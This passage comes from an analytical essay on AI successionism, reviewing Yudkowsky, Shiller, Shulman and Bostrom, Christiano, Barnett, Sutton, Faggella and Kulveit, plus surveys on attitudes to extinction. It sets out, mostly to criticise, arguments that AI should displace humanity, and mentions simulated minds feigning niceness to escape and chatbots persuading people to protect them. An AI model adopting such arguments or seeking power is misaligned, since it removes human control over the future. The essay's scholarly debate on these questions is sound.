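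The objections in the comments on the post are mostly about whether a preference can justify so much. One commenter observed that people are also born with an urge to hurt those who oppose them, and work hard to suppress it. People can therefore have an instinct without endorsing it. The usual answer is that vengefulness harms others, whereas loving one's family in most circumstances does not. But as the same commenter pointed out, a world reserved for humans might leave no room for conscious AI systems that would have enjoyed living in it.

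Another commenter argued that anyone content to be replaced by grandchildren is already a kind of successionist and disagrees with the others only about the terms. This overlooks the part of her view about how the change happens. Grandchildren do not require anyone's removal, and their parents choose to have them. The commenter's follow-up question, what makes someone one's own kind, is harder to answer. Shared genes would rule out an adopted child, while affection and a common culture might eventually let an AI system qualify. The commenter who had mentioned the urge to hurt opponents thought people could one day create beings more lovable than humans.

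Panickssery accepts that her preference gives other people no reason to favour *her* family. She expects them to share an interest in being allowed to favour their own, and in the survival of their shared species. An AI system would have no such interest unless its makers gave it one, and if it preferred its own kind, it could use the same argument. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) had already examined the comparison with family, friends and country as a defence of human nature, and found that Williams and Cohen had not fully developed it.

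The comparison with parents shows that people need no theory of human superiority before they may refuse to be replaced, just as parents need not prove that their children are the best in the school before refusing to swap them. The comparison is less useful for arguing that humans should stay in charge. Most parents expect their children to run things eventually, and many people live contentedly under governments in which no relative has ever held office. One participant in the discussion worried that even futures that count as good might be undemocratic and leave many people without a say. Someone who wants to avoid that needs an argument about who should hold power, as well as a preference about descendants.

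## Whether a future run by artificial minds could be good, 2009–2024

Panickssery would not exchange her family for better successors, and Cohen would have accepted such a trade only for a very large gain. Other writers asked how large the gain could be. They imagined a future in which artificial minds decide everything, perhaps with no humans left, and tried to judge it without favouring their own species.

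### How much of human values a good future needs

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that superintelligence could end humanity, expected the future to be dull unless the minds shaping it inherited human values in detail. Those values included the standards by which people criticise and revise their values. He would have been glad to see a galaxy of strange beings pursuing pleasures that no human could understand, but he thought only minds with that inheritance would bring it about.

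Yudkowsky imagined minds with all but one human value. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might care how life felt but not whether the feelings were true, and so enjoy the sense of making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A mind that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he said he did not know whether this was possible.

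Yudkowsky argued that even a highly intelligent AI need not recognise its goal as a mistake, because a mind can judge its goals only by standards it already has. A *paperclip maximiser*, the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal, chooses whatever produces the most paperclips, even if the resulting universe is pointless. Intelligence does not require boredom either. An efficient diner with a thousand evenings to fill might try twenty restaurants and then eat at the best one for the remaining 980. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

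Whether losing one value would make a future worthless depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has ten good features, each scored from 0 to 1. If its worth is the average of the scores, a future that lacks one feature and is otherwise perfect keeps 90 percent of its worth. If its worth is the product, it keeps nothing. Yudkowsky claimed that several features are essential in this way, but not that all are. A civilisation without music, for example, would be worse but hardly worthless. If ten features are essential, and designers have an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, their chance of getting all ten right is about 60 percent. With fifty essential features, the chance is about 8 percent.

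Giving an AI an unrelated goal alongside human values may do less harm than leaving out one of those values. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises the sum of a correct measure of what humans value and some unrelated goal. If the AI can satisfy human values very well with a little of its wealth, it will spend that much on them. On this view, values are fragile while people are trying to define them but fairly robust afterwards. A commenter on the same page replied that the world can also produce plenty of something that nobody is maximising, such as carbon dioxide.

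*Paperclips Can't Fight Back* suggests, more hopefully, that a superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal might spread many distinct intelligences through the universe because they would help it achieve that goal. But minds that exist because they are useful would have whatever experiences made them useful, and those might be unpleasant.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines fragility as the claim that small differences in values produce important differences in outcome under extreme optimisation. He separates this from whether an AI would try to seize power, which also depends on how easily it could succeed. In *An even deeper atheism*, from his series on "otherness and control" the same year, he points out that humans also differ from one another in their values. If small differences are ruinous, a future fully optimised for another person's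 values could look nearly as empty to you as one full of paperclips. Anyone who would trust a stranger with the future but not an AI has to explain why human values would converge, or else accept that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thought. Carlsmith's point is a better argument against letting any single mind optimise the whole universe than for giving that power to a human.

### Shiller's case for engineering extinction

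Yudkowsky thought good successors would be very hard to build. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, asked what people should do if it turned out to be easy. His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and physical decline, so the artificial minds will have much better lives.
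3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people then alive.
5. Resources are finite, and artificial minds would get more well-being out of them than humans do.

Shiller concludes that people should then engineer the extinction of the human race. He rules out force and suicide, and expects humanity to end because people have artificial children, or fewer children in each generation. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but does not say that it is a duty or that anyone should stop people having natural children.

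Shiller knows that the premise about consciousness is the most controversial. He considers it reasonable to think that people could never know whether they had created a conscious mind. But if science removed this uncertainty, someone who objected only because of it would no longer have a reason to object.

Shiller assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave human failings out of artificial minds, but doing so would mean solving a large part of the alignment problem. He spends more time on the objection that struggle gives a life depth. He replies that, if it does, designers could include the right amount of struggle, which humans are unlikely to have by luck. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. He also doubts that improving humans would work as well, because human bodies are hard to repair and need a great deal of farmland.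 His assumption about leaving out failings may be true of some distant technology, but it gives no reason to step aside for AI systems whose makers cannot yet reliably choose their character.

The principle about future generations rests on an argument about identity. A climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it eventually changes which people exist. The policy doesn't make people born into a hotter world worse off, since without it they would never have been born. Yet most people think it is wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain now. Shiller argues that "worsening" the future must then mean choosing a population with less well-being over one with more, so refusing to create a better-off population also worsens the future. Large policies also have both good and bad distant effects, and if only the bad ones counted, almost every policy would be forbidden.

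This is persuasive about how well future people should live. But the principle applies only when the loss involved is comparatively small, and someone who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick does, would count its end as an enormous loss.

Shiller judges the harm of human extinction by how the last humans would feel, and he expects them to have one another and their artificial children for company. John Danaher supports him on this point in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that robotic descendants could give present lives the continuation that Scheffler thought they needed.

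Shiller's peaceful method is unreliable because some people would still want children of their own. If 99 percent of eight billion people stopped reproducing, but the other 80 million and their descendants had three children per couple, the population would exceed eight billion again within twelve generations. Humanity would therefore probably not die out without coercion.

The premise about resources does not require human extinction. Shiller considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, and allows that a token number could survive in small communities for that reason. With this concession, he no longer argues for extinction, only that artificial minds should have most of the resources.

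### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom examined that claim in detail in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They started from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose by it, so utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. They used the politer name *super-beneficiary* for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguished it from a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans, a possibility that many philosophers reject.

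Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest are that software is easy to copy and may need few resources to run. In one of their examples, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also have better experiences. They suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating gains nearly as much. Designers could remove that imbalance, as well as the boredom that dulls repeated pleasures.

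Some of the other ways depend on a particular theory of well-being. If well-being is having one's desires satisfied, designers could create minds whose only wish is for at least fourteen stars to exist. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory. But if digital minds have moral status at all, the low cost of running them matters under almost any theory of well-being.

The practical difficulty arises even if a society never considers utility monsters. Suppose a government divides $100 trillion a year equally among 10 billion humans, who get $10,000 each. If 990 billion digital minds also qualify for an equal share, each payment falls to $100. The digital minds might live well on that, but the humans would starve. With equal votes, the digital minds could also rewrite property law. To prevent this, a government would have to favour humans or limit how many copies a mind may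 make.

Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely regulate the machines, perhaps by requiring parents to set money aside for each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make the duplicates share one vote. Applying the same rules to software would not discriminate against it. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

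They also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by this. Humans could still be far richer than now, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. If total resources grew a millionfold, the human share would be a hundred times everything humanity has today.

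The compromise is much easier to accept beforehand than to maintain. Once the digital minds exist, the 0.01 percent left to humans would also do more good if the digital minds had it. Agar thought this kind of claim gave humans a reason not to create such beings at all. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, but they worry about designing someone's preferences to ensure their consent. Few people would approve of parents who engineered a child's genes for that purpose. Still, the compromise shows that even a utilitarian has very little reason to insist on human extinction.

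### Which unaligned AI would make a good successor

People might fail to align AI and lose control to a system with its own aims. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when that would still be acceptable. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than 90. An AI that produced a future worth 50 would not qualify, even though that future would be far better than extinction.

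Christiano's most useful distinction is between an AI that deserves moral concern and one whose aims people should be happy to see fulfilled. A toddler, for example, deserves protection but shouldn't be put in charge of an army. He worried that compassionate people would confuse the two, especially once companies could build AI systems that were very good at seeming sympathetic. He thought AI could be compared to a corporation just as well as to humanity's children, the comparison optimists make. In a passage that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes, he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

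He nevertheless thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his main example, which is deliberately outlandish, people simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation, test whether its members are "nice" and, if so, give them the real world. To count as nice, they must be willing to do the same for another civilisation instead of risking extinction. If many civilisations followed this policy, the nice ones would in effect exchange worlds.

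*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on Christiano's essay, objects that he never makes clear how to measure niceness, and that simulated people could pretend to be nice in order to escape. They might also suffer in large numbers during the experiment. Christiano offered good successors only as a fallback. He preferred aligned AI because it would let people keep thinking before doing anything irreversible.

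### Barnett's doubt about human values

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, questioned whether an impartial person should share that preference. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argued that a utilitarian has no clear reason to think an unaligned future would be worse. Utilitarians value good experiences or satisfied preferences regardless of who has them, and an AI that displaced humanity would probably leave a civilisation behind, unlike an asteroid that killed everyone.

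Barnett thinks the paperclip maximiser is a misleading picture of that civilisation. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so he expects even unaligned ones to acquire many human ideas about what matters. This weakens the calculation about ten or fifty essential features, because a system that learned one from human writing would probably learn the others too. He concedes that an AI could understand human values without sharing them. But even an AI with a pointless goal might enjoy achieving it, as some people enjoy owning an expensive watch.

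Barnett also doubts that humans would use the future well. Few people are utilitarians. Most create other conscious beings mainly for use, as in farming, and many would rather preserve wilderness than fill it with happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether their AI systems were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious systems were cheaper, much as in an unaligned future.

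Commenters on the essay replied that human control keeps options open, since people can still create AI minds later if those minds turn out to be worth creating. Barnett answered that this is an advantage only if people are likely to choose well, and that assuming they are favours human values without giving a reason. One commenter expected much more of the value to come from people who deliberately tried to create it. If, to use invented numbers, such people had only 1 percent of resources but did 1,000 times as much good with each unit as ordinary spending does by accident, they would produce about ten times as much good as everyone else together. Barnett's estimate of the average human is therefore not enough to settle the comparison, and he would need to show that agents who deliberately try to create value would be no rarer among AIs than among humans.

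Another commenter asked whether fear and stress might be useful to intelligent workers, and whether minds in an AI civilisation could spend far more time working than enjoying the results.

Barnett thinks alignment matters a great deal to people alive now, since an aligned AI would try to keep them alive. But he opposes long delays to advanced AI, because it might make people rich and cure ageing. He cites the economist Chad Jones, who modelled how much risk of extinction such benefits could justify. The acceptable risk depends on how much extra income improves a life. Suppose life at present income has a value of 6. If every doubling of income adds about 0.7, a twentyfold rise adds 3, and a person should accept up to a one-in-three chance of death to get it. If no amount of money can raise the value above 7, they should refuse any risk greater than one in seven. Jones found that much longer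 lives could justify large risks even in the more cautious case.

The model does not cover who may take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. Someone willing to accept a one-in-three risk for a longer life has no obvious right to impose it on people who would not accept it.

### If the successors feel nothing

Most of these arguments assume that the successors would have experiences. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander wrote that if consciousness disappeared permanently, the future might be a total loss. He hoped that anything intelligent enough to outcompete humans would be conscious, but feared that only a few kinds of information processing are. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them.

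Barnett is more confident. He argues that octopuses are probably conscious, though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. This is good evidence about animals but weaker evidence about machines, because octopuses and humans both have living neurons and bodies that can be injured, and nobody knows whether consciousness requires either.

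A world without consciousness would have some value on some theories. Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), notes that unconscious systems might still satisfy desires, gain knowledge and form relationships, which some philosophers count as good in themselves. He doubts that these would be worth much. Few people would want to extend their lives by years of something like sleepwalking, even to write a great novel that neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously read. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might prefer the unconscious world, since nothing in it could suffer.

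Such a world could also come about without a war or a seizure of power. If everyone chose to become an upload and the uploads felt nothing, they would still say they were happy, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a digital one is worth 1,000 if the minds are conscious and nothing if they are not. If there is a 10 percent chance that they are conscious, the digital future is worth 100 on average. Someone who chooses by multiplying probability by value would therefore replace humanity, even though there is a 90 percent chance that nobody in the resulting world would feel anything. Many people would reject a method that leads to this choice. Even those who accept it have little reason to replace humanity completely, because reserving 0.01 percent of resources for humans would reduce the average only from 100 to about 99.99.

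Uncertainty about consciousness also affects how people should treat AI systems now. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reviews two proposals. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that people who are unsure whether a system is conscious should treat it as if it might be. Thomas Metzinger went further and called for a worldwide moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it could cause enormous suffering.

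Neither proposal supports giving the future to AI systems. If systems that might feel pain turn out to feel nothing, little is usually lost by having avoided hurting them, but everything would be lost by having replaced humanity with them. The cautious course is therefore to protect possible moral patients without staking the whole future on them.

Protecting AI systems may conflict with controlling them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, alter their motives and shut them down. Doing any of these to an innocent person would ordinarily be seriously wrong. This changes the case for keeping humans in charge, since control might require large-scale mistreatment.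 It also gives people who want to keep control a reason not to build conscious AI.

### Successors as insurance

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed a more modest role for artificial successors in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). As Erler describes it, they regard human extinction as a tragedy and do not want AI to cause it. But if a pandemic or runaway climate change were about to kill everyone, they would want artificial successors ready to carry on. This plan avoids most objections to Shiller's because the successors would take nothing from humans who were going to die anyway.

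Erler's first doubt is that the effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate of the risk this century was 6 percent. If successors would preserve a fifth of the value of a human future, having them ready would be worth as much as cutting the risk from 6 percent to 4.8 percent. It would be worth half as much if there were only an even chance that they were conscious, assuming unconscious successors were worth nothing.

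The insurance would also be weakest against AI itself, because a superintelligence that had killed humanity might want the successors' computers for its own purposes. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might already be in place to resist it. Erler answers that a network strong enough to do so could presumably have saved the humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence might itself be an acceptable successor, but Erler sees little reason to expect good qualities in a system that people had designed only as a tool.

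Lavazza and Vilaça allow for successors with no experiences. Erler thinks the plan makes much more sense if the successors are conscious. Researchers would then have to learn how to create consciousness and test for it, which is the kind of work Metzinger wants to stop.

### Successors who would use force

Alexander felt some resistance to being replaced by AI successors even if they were conscious and had excellent lives. He tested this feeling by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and have hopes and dreams of their own. He thought that even Larry Page, who had called Musk a "specieist", would want humans to fight back. Similarly, he argued, a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out their people would not be a racist.

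Williams had used a similar story to appeal to loyalty. Alexander relied instead on rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would violate whatever their species. He wrote that if they want to kill humanity, they are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace people by force. He also wanted them to be distinct individuals with some interest in art and philosophy, and did not expect such successors to appear by default.

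Rights give humans a stronger claim than loyalty, because an impartial judge could accept a claim based on rights. But rights protect people from murder and theft, not from losing influence. AI successors that bought land at market price, won elections and persuaded people to have fewer children would not violate any right on Alexander's list.

Carlsmith considered how humans should behave in return. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska before one killed him. Treadwell was right that the bears deserved respect, but he overestimated how safe he was with them. Carlsmith thinks people could fail to give AI the respect it deserves, or could misjudge how safe they are with it. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after the paperclip maximiser, he argues that human ethics includes more than a list of outcomes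 to maximise. People with very different values live together by tolerating one another and respecting boundaries. An AI that did the same might be a tolerable neighbour even if its goals seemed pointless. Carlsmith's comparison with human neighbours cannot show whether the AI would continue to do so once it no longer needed human cooperation.

### How people judge extinction

Philosophers who argue about replacement often appeal to what seems obviously terrible. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested what other people think in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In their first study, 78 percent of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad.

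The main experiments used a comparison devised by Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who cares mainly about the victims should choose it. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity can recover only if somebody survives.

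Different groups read different versions. The table shows the percentage of each group that judged the step from 80 percent to 100 percent to be greater.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become infertile instead | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
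| People die, and survivors would have a very long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples included 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 students. In the last version, participants read that if humanity survived, there would eventually be no war, crime or depression. Most then judged extinction to be uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths, but care about the distant future when someone describes it, and more so if it would be good.

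Successionists could take some encouragement from this, since the quality of the future clearly mattered to participants. But the people in that excellent future were human, and participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The experiment cannot show whether they would have minded less if happy artificial minds had preserved that knowledge and culture. The infertility version is closest to Shiller's peaceful extinction, but it had no successors either. It also produced a clear increase over the first version only in the British sample, as the difference in the American sample was not statistically significant.

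Newer surveys give similar results. Coleman and colleagues found that 66 to 70 percent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought human extinction within a century would be bad, 6 to 9 percent thought it would be good, and the rest chose neither. Most participants had imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average still considered the painless one bad. Two of the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, which successors might prevent, and a duty to protect future generations. The researchers did not ask whether those generations had to be human.

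## Open advocacy of replacement and its critics, 2015–2026

Larry Page reportedly thought that future generations need not be human, and in 2015 he quarrelled with Elon Musk about it. Musk gave his version under oath in April 2026, in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. He testified that Page had predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page supposedly replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that conversation.

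The story helped Musk's case because it presented OpenAI as a charity that he had founded to protect people from Google. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told". The physicist Max Tegmark supports the milder part of it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he recalls hearing Page argue that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk's word is the only evidence for the remark about extinction. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury later sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The verdict therefore does not settle what Page said.

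Page made his argument in private. Within ten years others were making it in manifestos, in lectures and at a conference, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch had named the view successionism.

### Following the universe

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022 as an online movement to develop AI as fast as possible. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes the aim as following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more free energy (energy available to do work). The movement has no particular allegiance to biological life.

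Verdon's argument starts from a result in physics. A process that releases heat into its surroundings is more likely than its exact reverse, in the ratio

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The physicist Jeremy England used results of this kind to suggest that matter tends to settle into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating energy, which might help explain how life began. Verdon concludes that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

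But the ratio compares a process only with its own reverse, so it cannot show that a civilisation of machines is more likely than a human one. Even if it could, the more likely future need not be the better one. A fire that burns a kilogram of wood in an hour gives off roughly 4,000 watts, while a resting person gives off about 100. If dissipating energy were good in itself, the fire would be forty times as valuable as the person. Verdon can answer that he wants civilisations to convert energy into *utility*, not just heat. His argument then depends on what counts as utility, which physics does not define.

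The argument from evolution has the same gap. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, including tapeworms, and Bostrom had already described how it might favour minds that lack music or consciousness. Evolution also produced compassion and curiosity, as a successionist can point out, but anyone who praises it for this is judging it by some standard other than reproductive success. They would have to judge AI successors by the same standard, and "evolution favours them" would no longer be a reason to approve.

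People who call themselves accelerationists do not necessarily want humans to disappear. Participants in the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* disagree about whether Verdon welcomes extinction or wants people to become posthuman. One participant thinks that what a mind is made of may matter a good deal, and would not upload their mind without first doing a reversible test of artificial neurons.

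The movement's well-known sympathisers are also hard to classify. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel notes that the investor Marc Andreessen called e/acc thinkers his "patron saints", that Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and that Sam Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me." Altman's line reads like banter. Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that people will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite of successionism. These examples show that building AI quickly was a popular cause, but they are little evidence of how many of its supporters would accept being replaced.

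### Sutton's case, step by step

Richard Sutton is a much more explicit advocate. A Canadian computer scientist, he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for helping to found *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk for a conference in Shanghai, he argued that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI without fearing it. Torres's Truthdig essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AI systems might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist.

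He set out the forecast in four steps when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025:

1. No government or other body speaks for all of humanity and can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

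Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI systems or to augmented humans, so even if every step of his argument is right, the successors may not be machines.

Progress in AI has made the second and third steps look stronger than they did in 2023. The first is true today, but countries do not need a common view of everything to restrict one technology. They agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it worked. AI would be harder to restrict, because countries would lose far more by giving it up than they did by giving up those chemicals. The fourth step assumes that intelligence brings power, but human institutions might prevent that for a while.

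"Inevitable" is also a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four premises. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 66 percent chance. To be 99 percent sure of the conclusion, you would need to be about 99.75 percent sure of each premise. Sutton is less certain about dates. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he had put the chance of something like human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Even if an event is bound to happen eventually, it might be decades away, which leaves people plenty of time to influence how it happens.

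Trying to stop something can be worthwhile even when the chance of success is low. Suppose a person values continued human control at 100 and would have to sacrifice 5 to resist displacement. Resistance is worthwhile if it has more than a 5 percent chance of success, and a delay would have some value even if resistance eventually failed. Matthew Barnett and two colleagues, in an essay on the future of AI, argue that people can only hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Even if that is right, who starts it and how carefully they do so could affect what sort of successors there are.

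Sutton's political advice would help make his own forecast come true. In *The future of AI*, a lecture in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) opposed fear-driven centralised control of AI, as he does of people, and recommended decentralised cooperation. He has good reasons to distrust concentrated power, which can be abused. But the first premise of his forecast is that no body is able to stop AI. He presents this as a fact, but it is partly a choice he is urging people to make, since following his advice would mean not creating such a body.

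In the same lecture, Sutton said that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and that, if so, people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He divides cosmic history into stages: dust formed stars, planets formed around the stars, life appeared on planets, and living things now produce designed things. People reproduce without understanding how their own minds work, whereas an AI's makers could come to understand its design and change it deliberately. This may be a real turning point, but inevitability is not a reason for pride, since the Sun will also one day make the Earth uninhabitable. Pride suits an achievement, and whether AI successors would be an achievement or a disaster depends on what they are like.

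Sutton thinks critics are too frightened. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he said at another Shanghai conference that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it. Some of them surely do benefit, but some companies benefit from keeping the public calm, and neither motive is evidence of how large the danger is.

### AI systems as children

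When Patel pressed him, Sutton treated people's attitude to AI systems as a choice: they can see the systems as offspring and celebrate their success, or see them as strangers and be horrified. The comparison with offspring repeats Moravec's idea of mind children. It is much warmer than an appeal to the universe, because parents usually feel that something has gone right when their children surpass them.

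Sutton has compared controlling AI to controlling a child, and said "We guide them, teach them" until they grow into their own beings. But guiding and teaching a new mind so that it turns out well is roughly what alignment researchers are trying to do. Children also start with human emotions and depend on their families for years, and a child who turns out cruel has only one body and lives under the same laws as everyone else. An AI system might have none of these features. The comparison therefore supports giving AI systems more independence as their makers gain grounds for trusting them, rather than full independence from the start.

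The analogy between AI successors and children is also weak because parents do not normally have to die, or lose their other children, for one child to flourish. Jan Kulveit, an AI risk researcher, objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future and that successionism denies them this. A successionist could reply that nobody is entitled to descendants who rule the world, and that people already accept immigrants and adopted children as heirs to their country. This is a fair point about who may share the future, but it does not justify excluding humans from it.

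### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, wants people to decide what kind of successor would deserve the future. He calls a being a *worthy successor* if it is so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. It must be conscious and *autopoietic*, by which he means that it keeps developing new powers and discovering new kinds of value. Biologists use the word for things that produce and maintain themselves. Faggella discussed both traits, and the kinds of succession he thinks people should avoid, in *AI After Us* (2026), an interview with the writer Robert Wright.

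In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. He admitted Samuel on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Faggella described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that now carries it. He thought people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he did not mind if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing.

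The researcher's consolation is weak, because a system can imitate the people whose writing it learned from without preserving them. Faggella's torch metaphor is better, but it does not support replacement, because a person can light a second torch from the first and keep both burning. If the flame is precious because it is rare, that is a reason to want many torches and to be careful with the only one known to be lit.

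Faggella's two criteria leave out how the successor treats others, so the murderous aliens in Alexander's thought experiment could meet both. Faggella could add a requirement of kindness, or argue that a mind with a deep enough grasp of value would be kind anyway. Yudkowsky and others dispute that prediction, and people would have to hand over power before they could be sure it was right.

Successionists often also argue that AI systems could become humanity's moral superiors. They could, but moral superiority gives nobody a right to rule, just as a saint has no claim on the neighbours' houses. The best successionist reply is that if human rule would cause far more suffering than AI rule, perhaps to AI systems themselves, preventing that suffering may matter more than humans' wish to stay in charge. Someone who accepts that reply still has to explain why people must give up all control and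 cannot simply stop causing the suffering.

Samuel objects that no cosmic vantage point exists from which one species is more valuable than another. Value is always value *to* someone, she writes, and humans are valuable to humans. This is Williams's argument, and it has the same limit, because conscious AI systems would be "someone" too and the future could be just as valuable to them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is more worried about people who accept the cosmic viewpoint and add up happiness from it. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. Philosophical arguments for such a trade already existed, but the people he describes might also be building the AIs.

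### Why the idea might spread even if it is false

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) focuses on why people find successionism attractive and mostly leaves aside whether it is right. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could escape human control, yet they continue to build it, and almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, frightened of extinction, anxious to be on the winning side of history and used to thinking of technology as progress. Holding all of this in mind at once is uncomfortable, and an idea that removes the discomfort can spread for that reason alone.

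Successionism removes this tension. If AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs, their builders are heroes, people made obsolete by AI are like parents succeeded by their children, and the future will be good. Successionism draws on ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, Moravec's description of AIs as our children, and stories of inevitable progress. Kulveit adds that AI systems may help spread such ideas, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can persuade people to protect it. He concedes that people more often relieve the tension by saying "it is better if the good guys build it" or "the risk is not that high".

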